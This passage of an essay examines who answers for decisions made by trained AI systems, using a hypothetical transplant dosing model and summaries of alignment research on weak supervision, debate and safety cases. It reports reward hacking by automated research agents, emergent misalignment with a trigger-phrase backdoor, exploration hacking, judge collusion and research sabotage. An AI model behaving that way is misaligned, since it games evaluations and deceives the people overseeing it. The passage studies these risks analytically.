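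Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties, although "easy" meant easy for smaller models. So perfect labels on easy cases may be enough for some tasks but not for others, and the clinicians could not tell from their labels whether they were enough for dosing.

### Could the model label itself?

If a strong model has already learned most of what a task requires, it may not need many labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no outside labels and had a pretrained model label its own training questions.

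Their method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, with no obvious contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct. For instance, once the model has labeled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true, it is more likely to label "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" as true, because both fit a single idea of harmlessness. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

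Training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on the right answers. Accuracy was 77.0 per cent against 78.1 at checking school mathematics, and 90.9 against 92.0 at recognising common misconceptions. On a test of which reply is more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with the model's own labels and 65.5 with labels from human raters. But the right answers in that test were the majority verdicts of four human raters.

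Wen and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments with human labellers on a task that models do better than people. Five people read pairs of blog posts and tried to tell which post a man had written. They were right 60 per cent of the time. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time, whether it was trained on its own labels or on the correct ones. Training it on the five people's labels did not produce the same accuracy.

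The method failed when Wen and colleagues tested it on a preference they had invented. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, because it had its own standard for good poems and could not have learned the researchers' rule from the poems.

Labels can supply this kind of information. A model may have learned from medical writing how tacrolimus affects the kidneys, but not how many lost organs this hospital would accept to spare other patients toxic effects. Clinicians could show how the hospital weighs these harms by labelling cases where preventing one risks the other. In version B, however, they labelled only the easier cases, where that conflict was probably least serious.

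A written instruction could also supply it. Wen and colleagues trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with no human labels, describing what they wanted as "more helpful, harmless, and honest". On average it matched a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

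People also contribute indirectly to the model's own labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as a search for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. The people who wrote the pretraining text may therefore influence the result more than the labellers, but they didn't know their writing would help set anyone's dose.

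### Methods found by automated researchers

AI systems have since found ways to use weak labels more effectively. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a team of nine AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong training with little human direction. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on the project in April. The supervisor and the student were again language models, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

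Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five more days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, so the 97 per cent is less informative than their best method's success on separate mathematics and coding tasks. Another of their leading methods made no measurable difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system.

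One method recovered 93 per cent of the gap. It searches the student's internal activity, without using the labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The search does not reveal which end of this direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels.

Very inaccurate labels are good enough for that choice. If the supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 two-way questions correctly and the direction, read correctly, gets 850 right, they agree on at least 550. Even if someone reversed any 49 labels, most would still match the correct reading. The method also uses the labels to help decide how much each example counts and as targets in a short first round of training.

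Another method drops half of the examples and mainly keeps those whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups the questions. It recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Under such a method, a clinician might label an unusual case correctly and have no effect on the model because her label did not fit that grouping.

### Labellers, developers and deployers

A clinician who labels a case weighs that patient's blood tests and history and decides on a dose. She endorses that dose, but nothing about later patients. She may not even know what her labels are for, and they would have trained the model just as well if she had been told the cases were for a teaching exercise. She does not defer to the model either, because she accepts nothing from it.

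The engineers who develop the model have much more influence over decisions about patients whom no clinician labelled. They choose which cases to send for labelling, which labels to discard, how much weight to give the student's own answers and when to stop training. Then they rely on the model to extend the labels correctly to unlabelled cases. Burns and colleagues explicitly make the assumption behind this, which is that a very capable model has some concept, such as honesty, that it extends "in the way we would endorse" if we understood everything it understands.

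Nobody has given that endorsement. A patient who would have agreed to an operation if a surgeon had explained it has not agreed to it. But engineers who have studied how the model behaves in many kinds of cases may have good reason to trust the training process. They can then endorse the mechanism while deferring to it on each dose.

The medical director deploys the model by deciding to use its rule on patients. She defers on the doses, whether or not she can still answer for them. She may also endorse the mechanism if she has examined the engineers' tests and found them convincing, but if she has only heard that the model did well, she defers to the engineers about the mechanism too. A company that builds a model and uses it in its own products is both developer and deployer, but a hospital usually buys its model from someone else.

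Developers may find it harder to endorse the mechanism as AI systems take over more of the research. People can still understand the methods that the nine agents found, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. But the researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify. An engineer who adopted such a method because it scored well would be deferring to an AI system about how to train the model, and then to the model about the doses.

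## Can people who defer answer for the outcome?

The medical director in version B adopted a dosing rule that she could not check and was given no argument for, and she deferred to it on every dose. The decision was not hers if only people who weigh the reasons for a decision can answer for it, but that standard would excuse too many people. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still answers for the result, and so does a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system he had the chance to check. If knowing reliance is enough to make them answerable, it may be enough for her.

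### When is it reasonable to stop weighing reasons?

The philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) why a sensible person might deliberately set her own judgement aside. Two people who cannot settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and decides. If one of them then ignores the ruling because he finds his own reasons stronger, he has missed the point of having an arbitrator. The ruling replaces the reasons the arbitrator considered, rather than being weighed alongside them.

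Raz thought that people are normally justified in deferring like this if they would act on the right reasons more often by following the authority than by judging for themselves. The clinician who does best by giving up her veto over a more accurate model meets that standard. Raz also left room for noticing clear mistakes. Someone can see without adding up a long sum again that it must be wrong, because the total is a whole number and exactly one of the figures has a fraction. A hospital could refuse any dose above a known toxic level and otherwise defer to the model. But that limit would not have saved the patients in version B, whose doses were only somewhat too low.

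Raz wrote mainly about legal and political authority, and a dosing model doesn't give orders. His argument is still useful here because it shows that a person who no longer weighs the reasons for each dose may have weighed the reasons for deferring to the model. If those reasons concern how well the model works, she defers on the doses because she endorses the mechanism.

The reasons she could have are less obvious if nobody can follow how the model reaches its answers. Durán and Formanek consider a similar problem about computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They start from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that scientists can gain knowledge from a simulation they cannot fully follow if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. They list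 four kinds of grounds: tests of the program against its specification and against measurements, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They think much of this extends to other uses of computers, but only where suitable methods for establishing reliability exist.

A hospital could collect evidence of all four kinds about a dosing model. Engineers could run it on past patients and retrain it several times to see whether the doses changed. The hospital could look up how the model's earlier rules had turned out and ask transplant specialists to examine the results. A director who studied all this would have good reasons to rely on the model, but none of them would explain a particular dose.

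Wood and Rebera (2026) are also optimistic. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people with good character and judgement can responsibly use systems that nobody fully understands, provided they know enough about what the systems do. One of their examples suggests how much can depend on a person checking the output. A security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a guard looks at the video and sees that he has no weapon. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon, nobody might be able to stop the attack, and its users could not easily set limits in advance because they might not know what mistakes to expect. A doctor who follows a dosing rule also sees each dose before the patient takes it, but a slightly low dose does not look like a mistake in the way that a threat alert for an unarmed man does.

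### Passing the question back

People who defer to another person can usually refer objections back to that person. Benjamin McMyler makes this central to his account of testimony in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011). Suppose a pharmacist tells a nurse that two drugs are safe together, and the patient's son says he has read otherwise. The nurse can answer that the pharmacist told her so, and the pharmacist, who vouched for the claim, then has to defend it. If the nurse had worked out the answer from a table of ingredients, she would have to defend it herself.

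A model cannot take over the defence as the pharmacist can. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* acknowledges that demanding answers from even the most sophisticated AI systems may seem implausible or strange. A language model would give the families an explanation if they asked, but it would not owe them a correct one. *In AI We Trust* describes an account of trust on which we can trust only those whom we could appropriately blame for betraying that trust. If the explanation turned out to be false, the families could blame the model only for malfunctioning, as people blame a car that will not start.

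It makes more sense to say that the director must still answer the families' question than to say that it passes to the model and goes unanswered, leaving a responsibility gap. The nurse may pass an objection back to the pharmacist only because the pharmacist vouched for what she told the nurse. Nobody vouches for a thermometer reading in that way, so someone who acts on one has to defend her own decision to trust the thermometer. If a model is more like a thermometer than a pharmacist, a director who relies on it has more to answer for than one who relies on a colleague.

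The director can still refer part of the question to the engineers. They told her that the model had done well on the easier cases, and they have to answer for that claim if it was false. But they never told her which dose any patient needed. She has to defend her decision to rely on their test results and use the rule on patients, and her defence can be only as good as her evidence about how the model would treat those patients.

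### What 300 clean cases prove

A person who tosses a coin knows the odds, but the director has to estimate the model's error rate. Suppose the engineers checked 300 of the model's doses and found no errors. If the model were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. At a 2 per cent error rate, it would be about 0.2 per cent. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, that could still mean up to about 100 wrong doses.

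This result holds only if the engineers drew the 300 cases at random from the kind of patients who will receive the drug. Suppose the group that later lost their organs makes up 2 per cent of those patients. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if all six doses were right, the engineers could rule out only error rates above about 39 per cent in that group. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would need about 300 patients from the group, which would mean searching some 15,000 records.

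In version B, the clinicians chose cases where they felt sure of the dose, so the sample was not random. If they left out every patient from the endangered group, even a million clean cases would have given the director no direct evidence about that group.

The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise an error. For the harder cases, clinicians could compare the model's doses with their own, but that would measure agreement rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, the hospital would have to give patients the doses and see what happened. It could start with a few patients and watch them closely, though a rare harm might take years to appear. Collision-avoidance systems are easier to assess because they do one narrow task, investigators can usually tell afterwards whether a manoeuvre worked, and airlines have used them for decades.

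Even a random sample can mislead if conditions change later. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses errors like that of the classifier that used snow in the pictures to tell wolves from huskies. A neural network might recognise cancer from non-medical information that someone accidentally recorded in the images. If every test image contains the same kind of information, the network will pass the test but may fail at a hospital that labels its scans differently.

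Ratti adapts the tracing condition to science and makes it stricter. At least one scientist must be able to follow, by the standards of her field, how a result came about, as a biologist can explain each stage of the standard procedure for copying DNA. A record of 300 clean cases would not meet this standard. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, however, so the record might still count toward it. The stricter standard suits science, where explaining a result is often the purpose of the work. A hospital can accept a drug that works for unknown reasons, but it needs some other way to find out when the drug will stop working.

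### When training has unexpected effects

Fine-tuning experiments show how far a model's behaviour can depart from what its developers tested. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. To their surprise, about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

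They also kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The hostile answers almost disappeared. The effect of the examples therefore depended on both the code and the circumstances in which the assistant supplied it.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but almost never otherwise. An engineer who checked 300 requests without the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

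Later work reproduced the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, including bad medical advice, and got hostile answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with the behaviour, and largely reversed the behaviour by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

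The clinicians in version B wrote careful labels, so these experiments give no reason to expect their model to become hostile. But the experiments show that people can choose every training example and still be badly wrong about what a model will learn from them. Vargas's objection to tracing, that people often cannot foresee what their earlier choices will lead to, would have excused a developer whom this effect surprised in 2024. It would hardly excuse one now, because the danger is well known and developers can test for it. An effect that nobody could have foreseen in one generation of models may be one that every developer should check for in the next, but these checks won't catch effects that no one has discovered yet.

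### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even if the director cannot know how the rule will treat every group, perhaps she can agree to answer for whatever happens. Champagne and Tonkens propose this for military commanders in their paper *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013). They are responding to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. He reasoned that punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless, and blaming a person who had no part in the act would be unfair.

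Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior officer could accept "blank check" responsibility for everything autonomous military robots do, in exchange for the prestige of her position. They admit that this arrangement resembles scapegoating, but argue that her informed consent makes it fair. They do not endorse using the robots.

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was careless, others may blame her whether or not she signed anything. If she took every reasonable care, her signature cannot make blame appropriate, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by saying that they do.

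Under strict liability, the law sometimes convicts people without showing that they were at fault. But Kiener points out that it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike a massacre. It would be fairer to let the commander decide case by case whether to accept liability, but then she might refuse, and nobody would be responsible.

Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead, which he defines as an obligation to explain the harm to those who suffered it. They may also have to apologise, find out how the victims are doing, and prevent the same thing from happening again. He compares taking on answerability to making a promise. A promise gives another person some control over what the promiser must do, since that person can insist on the promise or release the promiser from it. People who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer.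 If nobody owes them one, their loss is treated only as an insurance matter.

On this account, a person can take on answerability even after the harm, but only if she helped develop or use the system. A stranger's offer might insult the victims. Since nobody has to volunteer, Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. He thinks this would be fairer than strict liability because it commits a person to a serious conversation rather than to punishment. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* similarly calls for people to take on responsibility themselves, including people such as a radiologist who defers to an opaque system and cannot remove her own uncertainty.

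A hospital could easily write such a duty into the medical director's contract. This would largely satisfy clause (b) of the tracing condition, which concerns other people's moral reactions. Someone who has publicly agreed to answer for a dosing rule can hardly claim that she did not expect questions about it. It also matters that she agreed willingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that even a strict legal duty may not be enough if the commander does not feel that the system's actions are her own. If Kiener is right about blame, however, the families are entitled to demand an explanation from a director who took every reasonable care, but not to blame her.

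The director's agreement does not satisfy clause (a), because she learns nothing about the model by signing a contract. Champagne and Tonkens seem to recognise the problem, since they want the person who accepts responsibility to be "sufficiently informed" (quoted in Kiener). They compare her to a patient who consents to treatment, but a patient's consent counts largely because someone has told him the risks. The less the director knows about the rule, the less her signature resembles informed consent. If she knows enough for the comparison to hold, she already satisfies much of clause (a).

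Kiener's proposal has a similar limitation. The director can take on an obligation to explain the harm without being able to explain the doses that caused it. She could tell the families why she relied on the model, order an investigation, and make sure other patients did not suffer the same harm. The families are better off with someone who has to do these things, but she can explain the harm only as far as her information allows.

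The hospital may be partly at fault for her lack of information. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that gaps in accountability for AI come from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology itself. That would be true if the hospital made its director answerable for a model but never gave her the test results. The argument is less convincing if the hospital ran every sensible test and none could have revealed the danger.

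### Does approving one option feel like a choice?

People who have agreed to answer for a system may still not feel responsible when it fails. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights in which the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

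The correct action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the last flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ detectably. Faas and colleagues do not give average ratings, but their test statistic implies that the number of options accounted for roughly 36 per cent of the variation in participants' ranked ratings of their own responsibility, a large effect. Participants with one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Yet they made the best decisions in the first nine flights, because their only option was the right one.

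The paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI system. According to the abstract, their ratings of the system's responsibility did not change, but the results include a small, statistically significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

No participant in any group could have prevented the last crash, but those with several options still felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding choices that make no difference, which would make people feel responsible for outcomes they could not have changed. A person's sense of responsibility is therefore weak evidence that they had any control.

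A director who receives a single recommended rule is in some ways like the participants with one option, and she too may feel that the system has decided for her. But she has weeks to consider the rule, and if she rejects it, her patients stay on a protocol that works reasonably well. Rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The hospital could make her choice clearer by asking her to compare the new rule with the old protocol and write down why she preferred one, instead of asking her to approve the new rule.

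### Handing over whole tasks

AI developers may eventually want to hand over much more than a dosing rule, including the research needed to make later AI systems safe. According to one proposal, this would be safer than keeping people in charge if two conditions are met. The AI agents must be better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task, which is the capability condition. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, so that they remain at least as safe as those people until the task is finished.

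Developers could check the capability condition by working with the agents for several months. They could also remove a year of published research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscovered it. The trust condition is harder to check, because an agent might behave well only while people are testing it. If the developers could rule that out, and the tests closely resembled the task, they would have good reason to expect the agents to keep behaving well.

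The capability condition compares AI agents with people, which is a sensible way to decide who should do the work. But someone can know that a system is better than people without understanding its effects in the way clause (a) requires. Suppose a hospital's doctors give harmful doses to three patients in a hundred, spread across every kind of patient. A model harms only one in a hundred, but all of them belong to the same small group. A director who knows only that the model is safer overall does not know what her decision will do to that group.

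The trust condition is more useful for clause (a). If agents behave in use as they did in tests, anyone who knows the test results knows a good deal about what the agents will do. That would satisfy clause (a) on the behaviour reading, for tasks similar to those tested.

It would not be enough for a task that would take people years, because nobody could test the agents on all of it beforehand. The proposal would have the agents test one another as the work becomes harder. The person who approved the handover would understand the agents she had tested at the start, but a year later she might know only that those agents, or others they had built, were still running tests. This could be a very good reason to expect a safe result, perhaps a better one than human testing would give her. But she would know much less about what the current agents could do, or how they might fail, than a pilot knows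 about his aircraft after its inspectors have reported to him. To keep satisfying clause (a), she would need regular reports she could understand, and the authority to stop the work if they worried her.

### The medical director's answer

The director in version B passes the awareness test if she knew that adopting the rule made her answerable for it. She also passes the independence test, because nothing in the case suggests that anyone manipulated her.

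What she knew was not enough to pass the test of understanding. Her only reason for relying on the model was that it had done well on easier cases, but the hospital adopted the rule for harder ones.

But clause (a) also covers what she could have come to understand. She could have asked which patients the clinicians had left out when they chose cases to label. The answer would have given her a reason to watch the untested patients more closely or keep them on the old protocol, even though she could not have learned from it that the rule would underdose a particular group. If she never asked, responsibility for the lost organs traces back to that omission, much as it would to the pilot's skipped check. The families could then hold her accountable even though she had no good answer to their question about the doses.

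Suppose instead that she did ask. She introduced the rule slowly and monitored every group anyone could identify, but the harm occurred in a group nobody had thought to distinguish. She would have an excuse, and it would be wrong to blame her. If she had accepted answerability as Kiener proposes, she would still owe the families an explanation. She could tell them what she had known, what she had done to find out more, and why she had missed the danger.

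The test of unity is difficult because the relevant knowledge was spread across the hospital. The clinicians knew which cases they had skipped, and the engineers knew how the model had performed on the rest. The director expected to answer for the rule, but she needed to know both things to understand it. A table showing the number of cases checked in each patient group would have been enough to combine this information. Even without knowing anything about neural networks, she could have seen from it that no cases had been checked in one of the groups.

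She could then have adopted the rule only for groups with enough checked cases. She would still have deferred on every dose, but she could have shown each family evidence from patients like their relative. But the model would have been most useful for the patients whose cases the clinicians could not label, and many of those patients would have had to stay on the old protocol.

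## Who answers for outputs that no human judged?

The doctor in version A judged one debate about one dosing rule. Few hospitals could have a doctor judge a debate before every decision, so most of a trained system's outputs will reach patients without anyone having judged them. For those outputs, even people who once weighed arguments are in much the same position as the clinicians in version B.

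### Verdicts become labels

In training, a verdict serves as a label. The doctor picks a winner, and an algorithm adjusts the debaters to argue more like the winner in future.

Training takes far more verdicts than people have time to give, so engineers can train a reward model on the human verdicts and use it to judge the remaining debates. If doctors judge 2,000 debates and the reward model judges another 998,000, the doctors have decided one debate in 500, and the model's predictions of what they would have said decide the rest. When an argument is unlike any the doctors heard, the model has to generalise from their verdicts, and the doctors don't control how it does so.

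Once an AI debater is trained, engineers can use it without an opponent or a judge. It then gives the kind of answer that won debates during training. A doctor who judged some of those debates can defend her verdicts, but she never weighed the reasons for its new answers.

Amplification raises the same problem. In a step called distillation, a model learns to give directly the answer that a person and her AI assistants would have worked out together. The distilled model need not divide the question into parts, so it may leave no subquestions or replies to inspect. If it compares two transport systems and ignores wheelchair users, nobody can tell from the answer whether the person it imitates would have asked about them.

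Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would still call this a form of control. They define control as what people do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, including training on human feedback. They say such control can be harder to ensure than having a person approve each output, but may be the only practical kind when a system is fast or human review is expensive.

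Some debate training uses no human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is a language model, so no person endorses any step of an argument. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the engineers wanted.) The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then held up better during training if it heard both debaters instead of one, and better still if the first debater could reply. The trained models also answered more accurately. In preliminary experiments with an ordinary judge, the reply made no difference. The researchers call the result tentative, but it is mildly encouraging for human judges, who will also be weak compared with the debaters.

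### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the data centre is reset. To make the safety case, the developers would have to defend four claims.

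1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. The errors that remain are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim is about how training went, and no judge could settle it by listening to debates. Developers could offer a mathematical proof that good enough players exist, and show that further training has almost stopped improving the agent. But the agent might have avoided some strategies that would have scored well, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments, and a judge could not notice that they were missing. The developers would need evidence that no untried strategy would have scored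 much better. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, and they consider that a major gap.

Judged arguments matter most to the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete debate, in which the debaters develop every argument and counterargument and judges assess every branch. For the 1,000-step argument, judges would have to assess all 1,000 final steps. Nobody could do this for every question, so the developers have to show that short debates give nearly the same answers as complete ones, and that complete ones are nearly always right.

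The first part requires a proof like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered for prover-estimator debate. The second part depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training will reinforce a mistake that most judges share. Developers could look for shared mistakes by holding trial debates in mathematics, where they know the right answers, though judges might err differently in other subjects.

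The judge in the sketch is also a model that simulates human judgement, so even the claim that depends most on human verdicts relies on a model to generalise from them. The developers must therefore show both that people judge well and that the model judges as they would. Buhl and colleagues worry that a capable simulator might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

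Judging every final step might still not be enough, because a word can change meaning between branches of an argument. In an argument about a dosing rule, "safe" might mean in one branch that a dose causes no toxic effects and in another that it prevents rejection. Every step could be sound without the argument showing that any dose does both. Buhl and colleagues point out that judges who see only the final steps may miss such a shift, and that prover-estimator debate has no protection against it.

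For the third claim, the developers supplement past verdicts with a new debate on every answer and action while the agent is in use, and they retrain the agent on the results at regular intervals. The simulated judge decides these debates too, so people are no more involved in judging individual outputs than before. But retraining corrects the agent before it can drift far from what the judge would approve. Between updates, good behaviour depends on generalisation.

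The fourth claim depends on security and arithmetic. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1 per cent wrong, it will make about ten mistakes. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and the mistakes are independent, the chance of that many in one run is less than one in a million. If sabotage takes only 12, the chance is about 30 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since an agent could behave well in most runs and save its bad actions for one. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre between runs to make such coordination harder.

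They would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If one debate missed a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time, five independent debates would all miss it about three times in 10,000. But if the judge had a blind spot for that flaw, the fifth debate would be no more likely to catch it than the first.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their sketch would also fit the transplant unit poorly. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, but a dosing rule has to weigh lost organs against toxic effects. Its third and fourth claims also hold only where a few mistakes do little damage. A dosing rule is a single output that sets thousands of doses, and if a patient loses an organ because of a mistake, retraining the model will not reverse the loss.

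### Combining arguments and labels

If verdicts become labels anyway, engineers might use arguments to improve the labels. Ansh describes two designs that do this. In the first, a person compares two answers from a language model, but may first ask the model to criticise both. She picks an answer and says how confident she is. Engineers then train a reward model only on her confident choices, or on all of them with an adjustment that favours confident predictions.

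The labeller in this design has weighed reasons, so she can explain her choices better than someone who saw only the answers. Keeping only the choices she is confident in is riskier, because people who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones as well as the right ones, and a persuasive criticism could have the same effect. The selection would then keep some of her worst mistakes. It would also remove the cases that left her unsure, much as the clinicians in version B left out the patients they found difficult.

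In Ansh's second design, a stronger model learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of a weaker model. Engineers add random errors to the answers it learns from, hoping it will learn the task itself instead of copying the person and her assistants exactly. If this works, the stronger model will outperform the person and her assistants, and its best answers will be ones they would not have given.

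*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) adds a debate before weak-to-strong training. Given a science question and a proposed answer, one model argues that the answer is right and another that it is wrong. After several rounds, a weak model, again standing in for a person, reads their final explanations and labels the answer. A strong student model then learns from these labels.

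If a clinician took its place, the hospital would have a record of the arguments behind every label. Investigators could find out why she had approved a low dose for one patient, which they could not learn from the label alone. The record would help them if the harm came from a bad label that the student had learned to follow, but not if all the labels were right and the student extended them badly, because no one debated that step.

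To make this step less dangerous, Ansh suggests training the student on hard problems in a field where people can check the answers well, then using it in another field. The student would then have to generalise between fields rather than from easy problems to hard ones. For safety research, Ansh suggests starting with the design of secure cryptography. A hospital might similarly train a model on difficult dosing decisions for another drug, using cases where doctors already know the results. The medical director would then know how the model handles difficult cases, but not whether tacrolimus resembles the other drug in the ways that matter. Ansh also warns that a scheming model might recognise the field where people can check it and behave well only there.

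### Letting people choose the generalisation

In all of these designs, the model's inductive bias determines how it extends the labels to new cases. In 2021 Beth Barnes described a method that would let people decide this instead, which she called imitative generalisation. It builds on Paul Christiano's earlier proposal, "learning the prior".

1. People label a set of cases.
2. A model searches for a written hypothesis that would help people predict those labels.
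3. People judge how plausible the hypothesis is in itself, and use it to predict the labels. The search favours hypotheses that do well on both counts.
4. People use the best hypothesis to label some of the new cases, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

The score of a hypothesis *z* is the logarithm of its plausibility plus the logarithms of the probabilities that people, using *z*, give to the actual labels:

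score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + Σ log P(label | case, *z*)

In the earlier example, the clinicians' labels fitted a rule about age and a rule about failing kidneys equally well. Inductive bias would decide between the two rules in ordinary training, but in imitative generalisation a clinician who found the kidney rule nine times as plausible would decide in its favour.

Evidence can still outweigh her preference. If the age rule gave the actual label in each of 20 further cases a probability of 0.9, and the kidney rule gave it 0.8, the age rule would fit those cases about ten and a half times as well, which would be just enough to outweigh her preference.

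She could be wrong. Most doctors once found it implausible that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and a method that relied on their sense of plausibility would have needed a lot of evidence to reach the right answer. But if the kidney rule harms someone, she knows which rule she chose and why. Unlike the clinicians in version B, she can tell a thirty-year-old with failing kidneys why his dose is lower, even though nobody labelled a case like his.

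The final step still uses a model that generalises, but under easier conditions. People can use the hypothesis to label a random sample of the new cases, so the model is trained on the same kinds of cases it will handle. They can then test the model on another random sample. This test shows whether the model imitates people well, but not whether the hypothesis is true.

The method's main difficulty is the length of the hypotheses. A clinician can read a rule about kidneys, but the rule in the transplant case depended on interactions among dozens of variables. A hypothesis that captured everything a strong model has learned about transplant patients might be too long for anyone to read, or might exist only as the numbers inside another model. Barnes suggests that people could consult such a hypothesis through AI assistants, using amplification or debate to help them judge it.

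The clinician might then ask what the hypothesis implies for patients who have had a second transplant, and hear two debaters argue about whether that implication is plausible. She would endorse the parts she asked about and defer on the rest, like the judge who checks one step in a thousand. But she would have an advantage over that judge, because the hypothesis also covers future patients. If it can be searched, a doctor could look up what it implies for a new patient before the patient takes the drug.

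### Can someone sign for the whole system?

A person who cannot judge a system's outputs might still be able to judge a safety case for it. In 2024 Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", and said a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. One person could read that in a few weeks. If she weighed the evidence and objections and then approved the system, she would have endorsed the mechanism.

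Buhl and colleagues' format would help her because it requires developers to list defeaters. A defeater is a possible fact that, if true, would undermine part of the evidence, such as "The judges share a bias that the trials did not reveal." A director who had read this would have a reason to ask who the judges were and what they might all have overlooked. She would not need to foresee which patients would be harmed. The defeater is specific enough for her to act on, which is about as much detail as tracing can reasonably require.

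She would still have to defer on much of the case. She would need to understand the theory of training to assess the first of Buhl and colleagues' claims, and she would need expertise in computer security to assess the fourth. Like the pilot, she could rely on inspectors for both, if they told her what the system does and where it might fail. Manheim and Homewood similarly say that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer understands the system well enough, which generally includes understanding its inputs and outputs, its components, and how it responds to change.

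AI companies have only begun to write safety cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that they would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of its current practice.

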